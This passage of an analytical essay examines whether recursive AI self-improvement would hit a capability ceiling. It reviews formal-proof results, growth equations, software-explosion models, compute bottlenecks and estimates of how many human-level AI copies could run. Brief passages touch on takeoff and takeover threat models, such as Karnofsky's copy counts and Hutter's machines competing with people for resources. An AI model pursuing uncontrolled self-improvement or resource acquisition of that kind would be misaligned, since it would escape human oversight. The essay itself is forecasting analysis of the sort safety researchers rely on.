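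A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that it is the one mathematicians care about. The explanation published with the proof may also differ from it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different method from the paper's.

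Three more major results followed on 26 October. One disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of computer science papers rely on this assumption. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI formalised the disproof within a day and that three specialists will lead an outside review.

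Another result was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics, is logically sound. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem but did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

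The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang–Mills result a very important milestone. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten Balabans would have completed the work by the 1990s. On that account, the machine supplied labour that human mathematics had been short of, rather than reasoning beyond human ability. Witten guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no such work to build on, is still far off. A machine solution to that half would be harder to explain as human ideas plus effort, so his forecast is worth watching.

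None of this evidence shows progress slowing at the human level. In a little over a year, AI went from scoring a few percent on Tier 4 to settling problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. There may still be a ceiling above that level, which might show up, for example, in the unsolved problems on Bloom's list.

### Why mathematics may be special

A program can check a formal proof however long or strange it is, even if no person could have written it. Verifiable rewards are therefore as plentiful in mathematics as in Go, provided the model can write in Lean.

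Until recently, formalising mathematics was a serious obstacle. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. By September, Anthropic's AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the work, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. In November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. Each theorem that an AI can formalise could become a training exercise that is graded automatically.

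Few fields have anything comparable. No program can check whether a history of the French Revolution is insightful or whether a manager handled a dispute well. A human judge can, but slowly and at some expense, and a model that learns from the judge's approval may not get far past the judge's understanding. Ord suggests that performance may level off in these fields.

The recent record is much weaker for mathematical work that no checker can score. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI slop", and another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The model produced correct proofs that few people could read, which is roughly what one would expect from Ord's argument. The poor exposition may also reflect OpenAI's priorities, since the company has promised to improve it in future releases.

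Choosing questions is harder to score than writing. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems, and that their test measures only the ability to solve problems. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its questions itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to choose questions as well as solve them, though nobody has tested how good its questions are.

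The 2025 olympiad result also suggests the boundary can move. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and three former medallists graded them. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad. If a company can obtain useful rewards for prose arguments in mathematics, it might be able to do the same in law or economics, where arguments are looser but not arbitrary. Nothing comparable to the October results has yet come from those fields.

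### Whether the gains are general

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared element a common factor. Language models show a similar pattern on benchmarks. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at coding and general knowledge too. This counts against the idea that AI is just a collection of unrelated narrow systems.

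The common factor in benchmark scores is weaker evidence than it seems that one skill helps another. Newer models generally have more computing power, more data and more training on every popular benchmark, so their scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. To find out whether mathematical training makes a model more generally intelligent, researchers would have to vary that training and keep everything else fixed. The common factor also reflects the choice of benchmarks, most of which have answers a program can grade.

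OpenAI's own example has this problem. One of its researchers said that the training system behind the olympiad model had also helped to train a web-browsing agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. That is evidence of a general method, but programming contests score entries automatically, so the contest result isn't strong evidence about work that has no automatic score.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as a general gain. Ord draws on Chollet's later work, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, relative to the data and computing power it uses. A student can become a mathematician after reading a few hundred books, whereas a language model needs millions. By this definition, the October results would show very high skill but leave open whether the machine learns as well as a person does.

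### Tests that run out

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The hardest tasks in its collection take people about 16 hours, and METR warns that it can't use them to estimate longer horizons. If one system had a 20-hour horizon and its successor a 200-hour horizon, METR would have to report "at least 16 hours" for both, and a plot of those figures would show a plateau despite the tenfold improvement.

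The opposite mistake is to read too much into an infinite time horizon. As with Ord's example of the average time between failures, it would mean only that the system never fails at tasks like METR's, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. These tasks don't test learning from a few examples or having original ideas, so the system could still be worse than people at either.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, so that test, too, can no longer measure much improvement in its successors. In the same season, Astra scored only 3 percent on Bloom's list, where a model could still raise its score thirtyfold.

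## Automated AI research: what a ceiling does to the feedback loop

AlphaGo Zero got better only at Go, not at designing programs. A machine that was good at AI research could help design a better successor, which is the feedback loop in Good's argument. Any ceiling would eventually stop this loop. How much changes before then depends on how far away the ceiling is and how quickly the loop runs, and several researchers have tried to estimate both.

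### Three kinds of growth

Ord starts from an equation that economists use for growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The time that each doubling of A takes, in months, then depends on r:

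| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 28.1 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

When r is below 1, capability keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress can slow without a ceiling. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 months. A passes 1,000 about nine hours before the year ends and, in the model, becomes infinite at the end of it, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity.

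Some growth falls between exponential and explosive. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from each other, then dA/dt = kA log A. A eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. They usually think that the equation fits part of the rise and then breaks down, perhaps because of a ceiling. The simplest way to add one is the logistic equation:

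dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

If K, the ceiling on A, is 1,000 times the starting level, A can grow a hundredfold before its percentage growth rate drops by a tenth. If K is only twice the starting level, growth begins at half its unlimited rate and slows from there. A distant ceiling therefore has no visible effect on the early data, so a steady trend is poor evidence that no ceiling exists. Ord applies the same kind of correction to explosive growth, which can follow its original path closely until A gets near K.

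### The shortest possible cycle

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but people improve AI in steps. Someone has to design a system, train it and test it before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A is finite on every date and can't reach a vertical asymptote, which would take infinitely many cycles in a finite time.

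A thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. In it, AI researchers run on the computers they are making faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Ord's result rules out the asymptote, but it is much less reassuring about speed, because computers would then still get 4,096 times faster every year.

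The length of a cycle depends on what it improves. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, but Ord expects that loop to stall early.

Ord sketches how an explosion might go if each cycle improved AI by a constant factor:

- Before AI contributes much, human research drives exponential growth.
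- As AI does more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate climbs.
- Once the cycles are about as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
- Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If the ceiling were low enough, capability might level off while the cycles were still getting shorter, and the machine-speed phase would never arrive. It is hard to tell which course the process will take while it is under way. Ord points out that monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 could continue in the same pattern forever without reaching a singularity, even though it looks like the approach to one.

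### Returns that fall to zero

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include a ceiling in their model of the feedback loop. They imagine a company whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's stock of chips stays fixed and only software improves, where "software" means everything except computing power, including algorithms, data and fine-tuning.

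Software doubles, by their definition, when it improves as usefully as if the company could run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. Their r, which is not the exponent in Ord's equation, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The dividing line is again 1: above it, each doubling takes less time than the one before. They assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the effective limits, where no further improvement is possible:

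next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r)/N

N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the limits. The remaining parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the number of researchers suddenly doubled. It is well below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and share the same chips for experiments.

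| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests largely on opinion. Five AI researchers guessed how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and the other half to more computing power, so for software alone to make overall progress five times faster, software progress would have to be ten times faster. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

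Davidson and Houlden based their starting value of r on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They doubled this figure to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 3 because the company would have no extra computing power for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns would have worsened by the time the loop began. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they are too large for the final estimate to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that it is above 1 at about 60 percent.

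They drew values at random from these ranges and ran the model many times. In about 60 percent of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 40 percent it happened within four months. In about 20 percent, at least ten years' worth happened within a year. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years, and going from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3 took another three. Compressing 30 years of progress into one would take either an implausible 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of headroom or a new paradigm.

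In a variant of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking over the research completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30 percent, presumably because this version starts with higher returns and more room for improvement.

### How far away the limits are

Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They count each order of magnitude as a year of progress because the effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year.

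Two to six of these orders of magnitude come from comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. The human brain uses roughly 10²⁴ calculations to learn over a lifetime. The estimate assumes that training the automated researcher takes 10²⁸, making it 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, and allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. This is the firmest part of the estimate, because we know such efficiency is possible: human brains already achieve it.

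The rest comes from ways in which a machine might learn more efficiently than a person:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data, relative to the brain's number of connections | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
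| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination among copies | 3 to 10 times |

The large range in the top row comes from a rule of thumb that language models should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, but if it did, the same performance would need tens of thousands of times less computation.

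The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

Critics have asked where these figures come from, and why, for example, higher-quality data should be worth at most 300 times rather than 3,000 or three million. The known limits of physics hardly constrain the answer, and several of the ranges are experts' guesses. Davidson accepts that the uncertainty is wider than the model allows. When he raised the upper figure from 10 to 16, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The three-year forecast is therefore much less sensitive to where the ceiling is.

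The headroom could also be smaller. The paper notes that the training efficiency of GPT-2 improved a hundredfold in three years, and that Epoch AI has found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Even a gain of 6 orders of magnitude would far exceed that.

But even a low estimate puts the ceiling above the starting point. Suppose human learning is as efficient as learning can be, which is one way to read premise 2. The AI in this model would still have to become 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient to learn as efficiently as a person, so it could go through several years' worth of progress on the way. It would also have far more computing power to learn with than a brain has, so matching human efficiency would not limit it to human ability.

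Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy, handles limits differently. Users can set the limits of hardware efficiency and the returns to research, and the stock of chips can grow with investment. The model also allows for energy shortages and the heat that computers give off. Like Davidson and Houlden's model, it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single quantity, a weakness that GATE's developers acknowledge. So neither model can represent a ceiling on one kind of skill, such as writing a good history book.

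### A ceiling ten doublings away

A small example shows what a nearby ceiling would do. Suppose software can double only ten more times once AI has taken over the research, and the other parameters have their median values. Software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take 0.375 months, or about 11 days. With r = 1.2, p = 0.3 and N = 10, Davidson and Houlden's two rules give:

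| Doubling | r at the start | Time taken (months) | Total time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.23 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 3.28 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.63 | 5.76 |

All ten doublings take about 5.8 months, compared with 30 months at the old pace. Because software accounts for only half of overall progress, they amount to 15 months of ordinary AI progress, less than half the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The rise then stops at the ceiling. With a ceiling this close, the step from premise 2 to premise 3 is fairly sound.

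Whether this is small depends on the measure, though, because ten doublings multiply software by 1,024. A company with 1,000 human researchers would start with 30,000 AI researchers, and by the model's definition, the improvement would be as useful as increasing the number of AI researchers to about 30 million.

Nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump, when the AI workforce arrives. The feedback loop then makes progress at most 5 percent faster, because r drops below 1 after two doublings.

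This is also largely true of the median case, although its headroom of 11 years is awkward to convert into doublings. Davidson and Houlden count four doublings for each year of progress in a note, which would make 44. But if software doubles four times a year and supplies only half of overall progress, a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, and 11 years would be 88. Their ten-year results seem to need the larger count, because on the smaller one even the maximum headroom of 16 years would be 64 doublings, or only eight years of overall progress.

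With 44 doublings of headroom, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which is a little over three years of overall progress. With 88, it doubles about 35 times, or nearly four and a half years. With 44 doublings of headroom, progress at its fastest is a sixth quicker than at the start, and with 88 it is a third quicker. Whether r is above 1 matters a great deal in the extreme runs but much less in the middle of the range, where it is more important whether automated researchers would speed up software progress eightfold.

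Ord's minimum cycle also makes 11-day doublings hard to reconcile with training runs that last months, unless each new model contains several doublings' worth of improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training runs to get shorter whenever progress sped up, so the company had to use some of its software gains to speed up training, and their results hardly changed. But their test still allows training runs to get shorter indefinitely, which Ord thinks is unlikely.

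### Whether skill at AI research is enough

Chalmers's point that a self-amplifying skill could be enough, without general intelligence, fits these models. Davidson and Houlden's equations represent an AI's capability by a single number for how well it does AI research, so they don't require it to be good at anything else.

The problem with that number is that, in such models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the absurd result that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

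Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. "Capability" in his model is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is the amount of work it does on those tasks with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but human researchers hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the supply of AI labour never grows. A software intelligence explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

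efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli takes his central value, 0.61, from *GATE*.

He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving the most weight to the rate of decline in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Combined, they show efficiency growing by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means it multiplies by about two and a half each year. He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown by 0.86 a year on the same scale. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely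 above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra computing power, he gets capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, only efficiency was too slow, and in 7 percent only capability was. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had lower returns than capability in 80 percent of simulations. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ more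 than tenfold, from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

The capability result may be less certain than it looks, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder only because they are longer. On that assumption, an AI that can do every ten-hour task needs only more of the same progress to do every hundred-hour task. But some parts of research may be hard for other reasons. For example, a researcher can decide in an afternoon which question is worth a year's work, but no program can score that decision the same day.

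Suppose AI permanently stops at 90 percent of research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited computing power could then raise research output to at most

(1 − 0.9)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, this is 10 times, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm of which nine-tenths can be sped up. With σ at 0.61, it is about 370 times, because the people can all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and extra work elsewhere partly makes up for what they can't do. Either way, research gets one large boost, and then progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

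This kind of ceiling can stop the explosion only if it is below the human level on at least some research tasks. A ceiling at the human level would not have the same effect, because capability in Tadepalli's sense only requires AI to do what human researchers already do. His model never reaches full automation, but if an AI could do every task as well as people, its efficiency would be the only remaining condition for an explosion. The loop could then run without producing anything cleverer than a human researcher. Ord similarly describes models that track efficiency as models of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

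So skill at AI research could drive the loop, but it may not be a narrow skill. The work includes programming, mathematics, reading, planning, judging other people's results and choosing research directions. A machine that could do all of this would be specialised by subject, as a human scientist is, but it would need many of the abilities usually counted as general intelligence. A defender of the view could therefore reasonably argue that AI research is unlike chess. That argument weakens as AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks.

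### Ideas that need experiments

Even a complete set of automated researchers might not be enough, because they would also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli leaves computing power out of his model. Davidson and Houlden include it but assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour and computing power can replace each other. They collected estimates of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and tested whether the companies used much more computing power per researcher when it became cheaper relative to staff. If they did, the two are substitutes, and plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution,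 which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, inputs that are of little use without each other.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing power. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

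The answers differ because the largest models kept growing. A unit of computing power became much cheaper, but the price of an experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages. The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some can, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI. Their evidence is too thin to decide between the two cases. They had only 27 observations and assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

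If this bottleneck holds, it could keep premise 3 true for years even if intelligence has no ceiling, although each new data centre would let the AI researchers run more experiments.

### What AI companies report

The first half of the loop is already running to some extent. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

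Anthropic has also built an index of how much of its research is automated. According to Tadepalli, its researchers sorted the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

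This is a rapid change, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads. The share is also a poor measure of how much research has sped up. If AI could do 26 percent of research tasks without people and had unlimited computing power, research output could, under the formula above, rise by about a third with fixed proportions, or slightly more than double with σ at 0.61. The actual gain could be much smaller, because people still supervise the work and computing power is limited.

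Faster progress in AI would not prove that the feedback loop was driving it. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. In that later period, the leading companies were also more than doubling their staff each year and buying far more computing power. By the estimate that Tadepalli uses, better algorithms account for only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons. An explosion would have to continue with staff and chips held fixed, and no company has tested this.

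*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, presents simple models of how AI might speed up AI research. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them explain that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow even faster than they already do. Cunningham and Manish Shetty had earlier compared AI research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only those below a certain height. If that height stayed fixed, a huge number of AI systems would quickly pick all the apples within reach, so a burst of discoveries could come just before a plateau.

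Two measurements would help distinguish these possibilities. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all his other inputs combined. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. If those times stopped falling while AI took over more of the research, that would be evidence of a minimum cycle, but it wouldn't show how high capability could eventually go.

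## Many copies of human-level systems: fast growth without greater intelligence

Suppose AI can automate research, but no system ever thinks better than the best human experts. Engineers could still copy a system at that level and run it faster, which nobody can do with a person. Whether that would be enough for a fast takeoff depends on how many copies the available computers could run, what the copies could do together, and which jobs would still need people.

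### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a mind or group of minds could far surpass ours. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of minds, not necessarily superhuman individually, that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, by roughly the margin between people and other animals.

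Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), a ceiling at the human level excludes only quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought the distinction would matter little in the long run, because any of the three could eventually build the other two. Under the ceiling, however, the speed and collective forms could never build the quality form.

Hutter similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which he defines as a rapid increase in computing resources. Minds inside a computer would not notice a speed-up that affected everything around them equally, but people outside would soon be able to follow events only by recording them and studying them in slow motion. Hutter also separates an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into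 computers of the same quality. He sees the outward kind as the threat to people, who would have to compete with the machines for resources even if the machines got no better.

### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of this kind. He imagines engineers scanning the brains of very able people and running the scans as software. An "em", his word for an emulated mind, thinks and works much as the original person did. Ems fit under the ceiling almost by definition because, as Chalmers noted, a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the brain.

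In today's economy, a company can build a factory in a year or two, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up. If investors keep adding machines while the number of workers hardly changes, each extra machine adds less output than the last. Ems would remove this limit, because an employer could add another skilled worker as soon as it had a computer to run one. Competition would push em wages down towards the cost of that computer. The economy could then grow about as fast as its factories could make more computers, machines and factories, and Hanson expects it to double about once a month.

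History provides some support for that figure. By Hanson's estimates of past growth, farming made the economy double nearly 280 times faster than before, and industry made it double 60 times faster again. A similar jump would cut today's 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hutter, citing an earlier article by Hanson, gives a month or possibly a week, but he links this to superhuman minds, which do not appear in Hanson's book.

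A simple growth formula shows what else a third jump of this size would require:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × (yearly output / value of capital) − wear and tear

For the present economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 20 percent of output reinvested, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year. Capital then grows at 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Doubling every month requires a continuous growth rate of about 830 percent a year. If the owners reinvested half of all output, their capital would have to produce output equal to its own value every three weeks, about 40 times faster than now.

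Hanson's one-month doubling time requires machinery that can reproduce itself in three weeks, as well as unlimited workers. The workers themselves could account for some of that speed, since factories could run day and night, and ems would have little use for the houses, offices and roads that make up much of today's capital. But a chip factory now takes years to build. If self-reproduction took a year, the same formula would give a doubling time of about a year and a half, which is still ten times faster than today.

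Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, and other kinds of AI have advanced much faster than emulation. But Hanson's mechanism works for any software that can replace a worker.

### How many copies the computers could run

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the computers to run many copies. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second:

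10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The same amount of computing could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Computers that finished the training in a year could run 300 million copies at once, and those that finished it in three months could run over a billion.

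Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain to estimate what AI would require. He had in mind a system built around 2036, so neither input describes today's language models.

A rough calculation for a language model gives a much smaller number. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running does. Suppose a model learns from 30 trillion tokens. With the same computing power, it could then produce about 90 trillion. If a copy needs ten tokens a second to keep up with a human worker, that is enough for

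90 trillion / 10 = 9 trillion seconds ≈ 285,000 years

or nearly 300,000 copies for a year, about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The inputs are only round numbers, and chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. Still, a company with 300,000 expert researchers who never slept would have far more research labour than any AI company has today.

The gap may not last long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used in the most notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in under five years. If each copy needed no more computing power to run, the number of copies would grow by the same factor.

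In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the computers used for training in about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people. Five million at a hundred times human speed would do the thinking of 500 million, which is more than Karnofsky's estimate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* points out that the sooner such systems arrive, the fewer computers there will be to run them, and expects millions of AIs, or tens of millions at best.

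Running copies also costs money, and a company that rents its computers has to keep paying for them after training ends. But a copy that can do a well-paid job should earn more than it costs to run, and Karnofsky expects the earnings to pay for more hardware. The researcher Carl Shulman notes in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023) that extra computing power can either run more copies or train a larger model. At a ceiling, a larger model would be no cleverer, so companies would have more reason to spend the money on copies.

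### Whether quantity can replace quality

Vernor Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. It probably would not. If some problems are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, human-level systems would never solve them, no matter how many copies worked on them.

Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's 1999 game against an online crowd as an example of how badly large groups combine their thinking. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day to choose each move by vote, and several young masters advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves but later said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the crowd evidently played much better than its average member.

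The game is an imperfect comparison for copied machines, though, because the ceiling allows each copy to be as good as the best human experts. The copies would be like a crowd of Kasparovs. For the same reason, Tadepalli's point that no number of first-year students can replace Alec Radford matters much less if a company can run a million copies of a system as capable as he is.

What would the extra copies add? Suppose an expert has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem in a month. If a thousand experts try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

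1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

or more than 99.99 percent. Someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a formal proof but hard for a plan to reform a health service. The attempts must also be different. Copies of one system tend to share its blind spots, and a thousand copies of KataGo would all lose to the same surrounding trick. People who have had different teachers and careers make more varied mistakes, so a company might need to train its copies differently to get the full benefit of having so many.

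Human research shows a similar limit. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often opened up new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Team size may not be the cause, since people tend to assemble large teams for projects whose direction is already clear. In any case, a machine workforce could split into a million small teams instead of working as one large one.

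Those small teams would often duplicate each other's work. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption for AI research, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 23 percent faster, so a thousand times as many would make it about eight times faster. Running each researcher faster wastes less effort than adding researchers, because a single researcher remembers what she has tried. But a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments, and Amodei expects the response time of the physical world to limit how fast the copies progress.

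Despite these losses, the total could be large. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI and human cognitive labour are similar in size, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect AI to surpass people eventually, but the acceleration they describe comes from much faster growth in the amount of research. They expect mathematics and computational biology to move much faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics.

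### The tasks that still need people

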